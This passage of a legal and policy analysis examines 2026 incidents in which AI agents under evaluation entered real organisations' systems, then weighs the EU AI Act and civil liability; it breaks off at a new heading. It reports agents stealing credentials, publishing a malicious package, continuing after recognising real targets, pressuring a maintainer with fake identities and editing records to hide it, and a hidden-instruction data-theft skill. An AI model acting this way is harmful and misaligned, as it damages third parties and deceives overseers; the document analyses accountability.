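Anthropic began searching its own test records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Within a day it had found six runs out of 141,006 in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces them to a misconfiguration in test environments from Irregular, an outside company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open, and Claude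 treated the real companies it found as part of the exercise.

In the worst case, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real but continued. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public registry of Python software, and fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the credentials it stole there to get further into the company's systems. In the third case, a research model broke into one company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

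Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July, although the earliest of these incidents dated from April. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a fourth break-in, from January, that the search had missed. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. By then it had notified everyone affected.

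Anthropic's explanation also developed between the two reports. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. In September it identified "recklessness" in the model (a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task) and a tendency to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet. Both explanations can be true, but they suggest different defendants, because Irregular might be partly responsible for a wrong network setting, while Anthropic is responsible for the model's behaviour. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is sensible engineering and probably not an admission of liability.

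Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular had again misconfigured a test, and that a Meta model had exploited a flaw in an outside service. Irregular said that nothing sophisticated was involved and that the problem was the same one Anthropic had already disclosed, which means one contractor's mistake led to break-ins by models from two competing laboratories.

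Meta revealed much less than the other two companies. According to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, Meta did not name the affected company or disclose whether the model had exposed any data. Meta said Irregular had notified it about the incident. In an August letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked Meta exactly when it had detected the activity and when it had notified the organisations affected.

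### A government institute as operator

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. It ran a hacking challenge for agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In 10 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

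The most serious case was an attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and they stopped every run within about an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that in several instances harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

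AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. AISI admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

The case also differs from the other laboratory incidents because AISI had trained neither model. AISI was a well-resourced operator using outside developers' models with their filters removed by agreement, so responsibility could fall on AISI, the developers or both.

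### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic published further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). They include Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins and says they had "minimal real-world impact".

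More detail became public about one of them. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that one page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that Claude filled in its form, suggesting it might have information about a killing. A filter discarded the message as spam before detectives saw it, according to the Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

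CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. By then 81 days had passed. The tip did almost no practical harm, but only because the spam filter caught it. A detective who had received it might have spent days on it or called a victim's family.

In this incident, unlike the others, nobody had asked Claude to hack anything, and the form was open to the public. A law against unauthorised access may not apply to an agent that used a website as its owner intended but supplied false information.

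### Who learned what, and how late

| Incident | Began | Operator found out | Affected party found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | A maintainer challenged the code; AISI later contacted those affected |
| Hugging Face | 9 July | 20 July | Stopped it on 13 July; learned the source on 20 July |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach |
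| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | By 9 September |
| Meta | Not public in August | By 5 August, from Irregular | Not public in August |

Apart from Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer, those affected mostly learned what had happened because the operator investigated and told them. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, when its own earliest case was about six months old. Victims who don't know about a break-in cannot sue or complain, and the evidence they hold may disappear before they find out.

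Both companies had detailed transcripts throughout, but nobody was reading them closely enough at the time, which largely explains the delays. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and AISI had no system designed to monitor its tests as they ran.

### Two kinds of operator

The OpenClaw operators in 2026 were mostly private individuals, and often unknown. Nobody can ask the person behind MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Shambaugh, to preserve records without first finding out who that is. OpenAI, by contrast, is a company with lawyers, money and a known address. It could shut down its research model and lock away the weights, and it had stopped all training and use of the model by 25 July. Authorities can also demand its records. By 5 August a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about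 the breach, and the company has also faced lawsuits, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and questions from the European Commission.

The "many hands" problem that OpenClaw's victims face is also much smaller when a laboratory runs its own agent. In the OpenAI case, one company trained the model, set its task, chose its safeguards and ran it. Irregular's involvement complicates the Anthropic and Meta cases, but a contractor is much easier to trace than a pseudonymous skill author.

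The laboratories can raise defences that an OpenClaw operator cannot. They were running tests before release, partly to find out how dangerous their models were, and they say that the safeguards on their public products would have detected or blocked this behaviour. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about the products people can buy. Because the tests took place before release, the companies may also fall outside rules that apply only once a product is on the market. But they probably have a weaker case that they took reasonable care, because they had chosen to remove those safeguards from agents they were asking to hack.

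Testing the law on the laboratory cases alone would make it look better than it is, because those cases have a solvent defendant, extensive records and, eventually, a confession. Hardly any practical obstacles remain, so if a rule still gives Hugging Face no remedy, the fault must lie in what the rule covers or requires. The OpenClaw cases test whether anyone can use the rule without those advantages, but they may never reach the question of what it requires, because the claim fails first for lack of a defendant.

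AISI's agent and MJ Rathbun each put pressure on a volunteer who had refused its code on GitHub. AISI stopped its agent, worked with GitHub to remove what it had left behind, and helped to notify the users it had contacted. But Shambaugh, the volunteer MJ Rathbun had pressured, didn't know who ran the agent and had to publish an appeal to that person.

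## Does the EU AI Act reach autonomous agents?

Almost any agent is an "AI system" under the EU's AI Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the Act with its latest changes marked. The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". An OpenClaw agent that deletes its owner's email meets this definition, as did the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

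Gardhouse and colleagues point out, however, that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, and that agents do not necessarily qualify. Whether an agent qualifies depends mainly on its intended use.

### Sorting by purpose

Article 5 of the Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. It is also high-risk if its intended use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III, among them education, employment and the administration of justice. Article 50 sets a lighter requirement for chatbots and other systems that deal directly with people, which must disclose that they are AI. For most other software, the Act requires little more than that businesses support their staff's "AI literacy".

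Article 3 defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as shown by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. This definition works well for a program that ranks CVs, because its maker has to tell buyers what it does. But the maker of a general assistant can truthfully write that it does whatever the user asks, and Annex III's list of high-risk uses doesn't include that purpose.

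The Act defines a "general-purpose AI system" as one that can serve a variety of purposes. Such a system is not high-risk merely because someone could put it to a high-risk use. Article 9 requires providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only for systems that are already high-risk.

Osmond and Jego (2026) compare legal definitions of agents in *Mind the Gap* and call the Act's reliance on a static purpose its "foundational flaw". They argue that an agent works out its own steps as it goes, so its developer cannot foresee any of the intermediate actions. This is probably too strong. A developer cannot predict which email an agent will delete, but can easily predict that an agent with permission to delete email will sometimes delete the wrong one. A better objection is that Article 6 classifies an agent by its stated purpose, while much of the danger depends on its permissions.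 Giving an OpenClaw installation a bank login makes it far more dangerous but doesn't change its class under the Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The high-risk rules also do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The opening recitals of the official text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies.

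| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; disclosure duties for chatbots and AI-made content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

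Therefore, no operator or laboratory could have broken the high-risk rules in any of the 2026 incidents. For agents, the duties on model developers are the main part of the Act in force today.

### Provider, deployer or neither

Article 3 defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10) repeats this exclusion for private individuals but adds "purely" before "personal".

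OpenAI is plainly the provider of ChatGPT Agent. It is harder to identify a provider for OpenClaw. The framework cannot infer anything until someone connects a model to it, so its maintainer arguably publishes a component rather than an AI system. The model developer supplies a model and may never have heard of the agent. The operator connects the model to the framework, writes a personality file and gives the agent passwords. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so the operator may have become a provider without knowing it.

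Osmond and Jego think the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down when, for example, someone takes an open-weight model, wraps it in a loop that lets it act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. They find no clear framework in the Act for attributing the resulting agent's actions. The problem is smaller when a firm such as Tencent sells a ready-made service based on OpenClaw, because the customer buys the whole agent under that firm's name.

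Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source AI systems from the Act unless somebody places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the bans in Article 5 or the disclosure duties in Article 50. Open-source models have a separate, narrower exemption. A developer who publishes a model's weights under a free licence can skip some of the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

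OpenClaw's MIT licence probably brings its maintainers within the open-source exemption in Article 2(12), if the framework counts as an AI system. It is less clear whether the exemption covers an agent built from OpenClaw and a closed model like Claude, because nobody has released that combination under any licence.

### Duties on the model developer

These rules apply regardless of purpose. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a notice dated the day after enforcement began, the European Commission observes that general-purpose models can be used in many tools, "including AI agents". Every developer of such a model must document it, pass information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

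Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and have a "significant impact on the Union market" through the models' reach or their effects on matters such as public security and fundamental rights. The Commission's notice lists loss of control and cyber offence among them. This part of the Act therefore requires developers to consider what a model might do when acting as an agent, regardless of its intended use.

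The duty still concerns large-scale harm. A developer can satisfy it completely and release a model that occasionally writes a cruel blog post.

### Reporting a serious incident

Article 3 defines a serious incident by its result. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
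- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*Article 73* of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report any serious incident to the national authority where it occurred. They have 15 days from becoming aware of it, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several countries. They must then investigate, and until they have informed the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This might be difficult with an agent like OpenClaw, which edits its own memory and personality files and so may change the evidence if it is left running.

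Article 73's reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems. Developers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission had to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but in September it was still circulating a draft (European Commission, 2025). The draft expressly excludes the Article 55 duty, which is the only one of the two that could apply to a laboratory's agents in 2026.

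### A hobbyist's agent defames a stranger

The operator of MJ Rathbun, the OpenClaw agent that attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh, is still anonymous. If the operator turned out to live in Lyon, distance would not be an obstacle to applying the EU AI Act.

The agent is an AI system, but it is not high-risk, because fixing bugs in scientific software and blogging about the work is not an Annex III use. The operator ran it unpaid as a "social experiment", which is a clear case of non-professional activity. Shambaugh's lawyer could reasonably reply that publishing attacks on a named person online is not "purely" personal, but winning that argument would achieve little. As the deployer of a system that is not high-risk, the operator would have to disclose certain AI-made content, including text published to inform people about matters of public interest, but no article would require the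 operator to stop the agent from publishing falsehoods about someone.

Article 5 comes closer to covering the post, but probably does not. It bans the use of AI that deploys "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and the post was arguably meant to pressure a volunteer into accepting code. But the technique must also distort a person's behaviour and cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that is likely to do significant harm. Shambaugh had refused the code, and there is no sign that he changed his mind.

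Peter Steinberger, then OpenClaw's maintainer, had released it under a free licence and could invoke the exemption in Article 2(12). That exemption does not cover the disclosure duties, which since August may require whoever counts as the provider of an OpenClaw agent to make it identify itself as an AI to the strangers it talks to. But those duties did not yet apply when the attack happened in February, and Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an AI.

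As for the model developers, one defamatory post is not a systemic risk. Shambaugh's worry is closer to thousands of agents harassing people automatically, which might be one. But he would have to show that the risk was specific to the most capable models.

The operator in Lyon has probably broken no rule in the Act. Shambaugh would also struggle to find somebody to complain to. The AI Office has an online complaint tool, but it covers only the AI systems the Office supervises, which are those in the largest platforms and search engines and those whose provider also made the underlying model. National authorities supervise the rest, but they could not open a case against an operator nobody has identified.

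### A firm uses the same agent to screen applicants

Suppose a recruitment company in Lyon installs the same software, connects it to the same model and tells it to read applications and shortlist ten people for each job.

Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruitment, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. OpenClaw's maintainers never offered it for recruitment, but under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The company is therefore both provider and deployer. It can't rely on the personal-use exclusion, and the open-source exemption no longer applies once someone puts a system into service as high-risk.

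Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they do only a "narrow procedural task". An agent that only renamed files might qualify. But the exemption doesn't cover any system that profiles people, and ranking candidates on their likely performance is profiling in the ordinary legal sense.

So the Act clearly applies, and from 2 December 2027 the company must set up a risk-management process and repeat it throughout the agent's life, test the agent against metrics set in advance, prepare technical documentation, keep logs and arrange human oversight. Article 10 also sets standards for the model's training data, which the company has never seen. The model's developer owes some documentation to businesses that build on the model, but the company may get no help from the third parties who wrote the agent's skills,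 because Article 25 exempts people who publish free and open-source components from the duty to assist the provider of a high-risk system.

The company also has to decide when a change to the agent requires a new assessment. The Act treats a change as a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or its purpose. Every new skill, model update or connected account could meet that definition. A sensible company would probably freeze the configuration and not let the agent install anything, but that would remove much of the reason for using OpenClaw.

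If the agent rejected women more often than men for no good reason, the company would have to report it within 15 days as a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights. It would not have to prepare a fundamental rights impact assessment beforehand, because that duty covers only certain deployers of Annex III systems, mostly public bodies and private firms that provide public services. A city council using the agent to hire staff would have to prepare one from the same date in December 2027. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for the assessment until 15 January.

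In December 2026 the company owes almost none of this, and a rejected applicant has to look to discrimination and data-protection law.

Here the operator declared a purpose, but a small firm might just tell its agent to keep the inbox under control. If twenty job applications arrive and the agent moves eight of them to a folder called "probably not", the effect on those eight people is the same as in the recruitment company's case. But nobody intended a hiring system, and it is doubtful that the firm has one under the wording of Article 3. A regulator could argue that the firm gave the agent this purpose by letting it continue, but the regulator might never hear about it.

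### The Hugging Face breach and the research exemption

OpenAI provides advanced general-purpose models and has signed the Commission's code of practice on them. The dispute is over whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing. The doubts about hobbyists and job screening don't arise in this case.

Three provisions favour OpenAI:

- Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
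- Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service".
- Article 3(63) leaves out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

Recital 25, an explanatory passage in the Act, justifies the exclusions on the grounds that the Act should respect freedom of science and "should not undermine research and development activity". The European Commission's public guidance page, *Scope and objectives*, also says that research, development and prototyping before release are "not subject to this regulation".

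The Commission nevertheless holds that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Lawyers including Barry Scannell disagree and regard testing as plainly outside the Act. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports the same objection, that the research exemption covers the laboratories' tests.

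### Testing the two readings

Little in the Act's text supports the idea that an escape ends the exemption. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face, whose staff spent days trying to get the agents out. The Act uses the phrase "impact on the Union market" in its definition of systemic risk, to describe the kind of harm a developer must guard against. The phrase doesn't determine which models the Act covers.

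The last sentence of Article 2(8) might help the Commission: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." Agents attacking a real company's servers are in real-world conditions in the everyday sense, but the Act defines such testing more narrowly, as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside a simulation. The sentence would apply more naturally to a test like the one run by the UK's AI Security Institute, which deliberately gave its agents internet access, though even that test was not meant to check compliance with EU law.

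A court could interpret the Act by its purpose. The lawmakers wanted to protect laboratory work, but it is doubtful that they meant to protect a laboratory whose experiment was running on somebody else's computers. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that experts disagree about what the AI Office can do about a model before its release. A court that took the product-law structure seriously would probably hesitate to extend the Act this far based on its purpose alone.

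The lifecycle argument is better, but it works only for some models. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research before these incidents, separates two questions that the public debate tends to merge: whether the Act covers a model, and what a developer must do before releasing a covered model. Article 55 and the code of practice require precautions along the entire lifecycle, but this requirement concerns only the second question.

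The Act applies differently to the two models in OpenAI's test. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model. If it was already on the EU market in July, Article 2(8) did not exempt the test, because that exclusion covers only activity before a model is placed on the market. If it reached the EU market later, the Commission can argue that the lifecycle duties also covered its earlier testing, although OpenAI would cite Article 2(8) in response. The other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It has never been on the market, so it is hard to see when the lifecycle duties could have started to apply. This result is uncomfortable because a developer could keep its most dangerous model outside the Act by never selling it.

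Internal deployment, Pistillo's main subject, offers a way to avoid part of that result. A company deploys a model internally when it uses an unreleased model for its own work, such as writing code or running its legal department. Pistillo concludes that this triggers the Act unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research, while testing before internal deployment arguably remains outside the Act. Pistillo still treats the question as open, and notes that California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, while the AI Act never explicitly says that it covers internal models or systems.

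Under Pistillo's test, the exemption seems to cover the Hugging Face breach, at least for the research model, because OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure what the models could do, not using the models to get work done. The result might change if the research model was also doing ordinary work at the company, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was. The Act may also not apply because "putting into service" for a company's own use means use in the Union, and it is not clear that OpenAI's tests took place there. Pistillo considers other ways the Act could apply, including a provision for systems whose output is used in the EU, but calling a break-in the "use" of an output strains the language.

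The exemption is probably weakest in the least harmful case, the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. That model had been on the market since 2025, so Anthropic cannot easily describe work with it in July 2026 as activity before its release. But the tip went to an American police force and was filtered as spam, so it is a poor example of systemic risk in Europe.

Even if OpenAI wins all of these arguments, its testing would be exempt only from the AI Act, and Article 2(8) would still require it to comply with other EU law.

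### What the Commission has done

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the breach, although the duties on model developers had already applied for a year. OpenAI might argue that it can't be fined for its conduct in July because nobody could have imposed a fine then. The Commission might avoid this objection by focusing on what the company did, or failed to do, from August onwards.

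On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts to discuss loss-of-control incidents and whether models are becoming harder to monitor, according to its page on the panel. Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced in Dublin that the AI Office had sent out formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin writes that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

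According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the panel that the AI Office had started with the developers of the world's most advanced models. Its questions concerned external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She did not name the companies. According to a report that Uuk summarises, the Commission went back to OpenAI and Anthropic in November with more pointed questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response.

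Whether any European organisation was affected matters legally as well as politically. If none was, the Commission has little basis for its theory that the escape brought the model within the Act.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources also said the Commission might get round the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case would then be about OpenAI's safety process, and the break-in would only be evidence about that process. This looks like the Commission's best theory, but it still requires a model that the Act covers.

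The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly sales, or €15 million if that is more, but none of the money would go to Hugging Face. The Commission can also demand access to a model, order measures to reduce its risks, restrict it, or have it withdrawn or recalled. These last powers are strong when applied to a product, but they would do little about a research model that OpenAI had already shut down. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin made a similar point to Soares, that providers can say they have fixed the problem or moved to a different model. Pandit suggests holding OpenAI and Anthropic to the code of practice they signed, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents.

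Soares reports that EU officials have admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a report required under the Act after an accident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. If the Commission considers that report mandatory, it is already treating some testing accidents as within the Act, regardless of its public guidance on research.

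The AI Office is small for this work. Before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Outside investigators needed six days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face breach alone. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test, so the office now has at least three laboratories to follow. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, told Soares that the legal powers exist but the office needs more political backing, money and expertise.

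An open letter that Uuk describes, from campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, raises a related problem. The strictest duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and the signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for strict enforcement.)

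### Can guidance and standards make the Act fit?

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's problems go beyond staffing. They examine how it deals with unreliable performance, misuse, privacy, fairness and oversight, and find it inadequate on each. For performance, the Act relies on accuracy, consistency and robustness, which suit a system that gives one answer to one question. An agent can get every step roughly right and still produce a result nobody wanted. The oversight rules have an even more obvious problem, because people buy agents so that they don't have to watch them.

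The AI Office supervises an agent whose maker also trained the model, and national authorities supervise most others. ChatGPT Agent therefore has one supervisor, while an OpenClaw agent running on an OpenAI model has at least two, one for the model and another for the system the operator built around it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this division could delay intervention. They are also skeptical of the Act's reliance on standards and codes that the industry helps to write.

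The usual reply is that the Act was designed to be filled in later. The Commission can issue guidelines, standards bodies can define what "robustness" means for a system that takes many steps, and a code of practice can be rewritten faster than a statute. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves offer some support for this view. They find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, but that the code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive precautions against it.

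Article 7 is probably the strongest support for the reply. It lets the Commission add new high-risk uses to Annex III without a new law. In doing so, the Commission must consider, among other factors, how autonomously a system acts and whether a human can override it, which seems to fit agents. But any addition must fall within an area Annex III already lists. The Commission could add a new use of agents in employment or education, but not "a general assistant with access to email, files and money", because that isn't an area of use.

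Guidance has the same limit, because it can clarify the Act's text but not change it. It could usefully settle whether an operator who assembles an OpenClaw agent is a provider, and state what a laboratory must do to isolate a model before testing its hacking ability. Pandit has suggested something like the latter, including restrictions on internet access until a developer has fixed the model's safety problems. But guidance could not make a private hobbyist a deployer, or treat an unreleased model as having been placed on the market.

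The reply also depends on work that is often late. The EU postponed the high-risk rules largely because the standards were not ready. The Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, held its second meeting on 16 November. According to Uuk, its members were still discussing at that point whether the forum should work on AI agents.

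## Who must pay when an agent causes harm?

A victim who wants compensation has to bring a civil claim. Tim Mackey, chief legal officer of the technology investor SoftBank, notes in *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* that the AI Act does not address what happens once an agent has caused harm. The claim therefore has to rest on older law: contract, negligence, the rules on responsibility for employees and agents, or product liability. Each requires different proof, and a claimant can use several at once.

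In a hypothetical case, a florist in Cologne trades as a limited company and pays a freelance bookkeeper. The bookkeeper runs OpenClaw on a laptop, connects it to an American company's model and gives it access to the florist's office computer. The bookkeeper also installs a skill from ClawHub, advertised as a tool for merging duplicate entries. The skill's author, who uses a pseudonym, has hidden an instruction in it to copy customer lists to an outside server and delete the originals. One night the agent deletes 4,000 customer records. The florist spends €12,000 rebuilding the list and loses perhaps €20,000 in orders.

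The case is invented, but security researchers found skills on ClawHub in 2026 that stole data in much this way.

### The florist's contract

The florist's best claim is against the bookkeeper, because the two have a contract. Under section 280 of the German Civil Code, the florist has to prove a breach of duty and a resulting loss, but the bookkeeper has to prove they were not at fault. That would be difficult, because OpenClaw's documentation includes a warning to treat strangers' skills as untrusted code. The florist can also claim lost profit, which some other routes exclude. But the bookkeeper is a freelancer who may not have €32,000 and may have limited their liability in the contract.

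The bookkeeper could try to recover the money from someone else, but has little basis for a claim. OpenClaw's licence disclaims any warranty, model developers usually cap their liability in their terms of service, and the skill's author has made no promises under a real name. Banks are also leaving such losses with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses.

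Contract law also determines whether an agent's deals bind its operator, and the law on this is fairly settled. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld trades that two parties' programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, because software has no knowledge of its own. A traveller whose agent books the wrong hotel will therefore probably have to pay the hotel.

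People outside the contract need a legal basis other than contract to claim compensation. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else to make room. The person who lost the place had no contract with the agent's user.

### Why a software agent is not a legal agent

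In law, an agent is a person who acts for somebody else, called the principal. Deals that the agent makes within their authority bind the principal. Under vicarious liability, an employer in many countries must also pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every care. If the florist could treat OpenClaw as the bookkeeper's employee, the florist would only have to show that OpenClaw had behaved badly.

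*OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by Winston Ma of New York University, argues that OpenClaw closely fits the traditional idea of agency. The user delegates a goal, the software chooses the method, and the consequences fall on the user. But Ma also points out that nobody can sue the software.

A deeper problem with the analogy is that vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong, so somebody must first have committed a wrong. Mackey writes that without a human agent or employee the doctrine "fails by definition". The American Law Institute took the same view in its 2006 restatement of agency law, which classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. German contract law holds a business responsible for the fault of its helpers,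 but the prevailing view there is that software cannot be at fault.

Courts have mostly treated software as its user's tool, and in several cases this helped the claimant. In 1972 an American appeals court held an insurer to a lapsed policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave wrong advice on refunds. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

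In those cases, a company had made a statement or a deal through its software. When an agent instead damages a stranger's property, treating it as a tool rather than as an employee can leave the victim worse off. An employer has to pay for harm caused by an employee's carelessness even if the employer was careful, but the user of a tool normally pays only for using it carelessly. If the bookkeeper had checked the skill thoroughly and it had still deleted the records, the bookkeeper might owe nothing in negligence, although an employer whose human assistant had carelessly deleted them would have to pay.

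To get round this, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 judging a program's behaviour by an objective standard, such as reasonable care, and holding the people who design and use it responsible. French law may already come close to this, because Article 1242 of the Civil Code makes people liable without fault for things in their custody, but it is unsettled whether software counts as a "thing".

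Vicarious liability still works where a human made the mistake. If the bookkeeper worked for an accounting firm, an English or American court would probably hold the firm responsible for the careless choice of skill, even if it didn't know its staff used OpenClaw. In Germany the firm could defend itself against a non-contractual claim by proving that it had chosen and supervised the employee carefully. A software company can also be a legal agent. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed a rejected job applicant's discrimination claim to proceed in *Mobley v. Workday*, on the theory that Workday, which sells screening software, had acted as the agent of employers. The alleged agent was Workday itself, which can pay damages.

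### What the florist must prove in negligence

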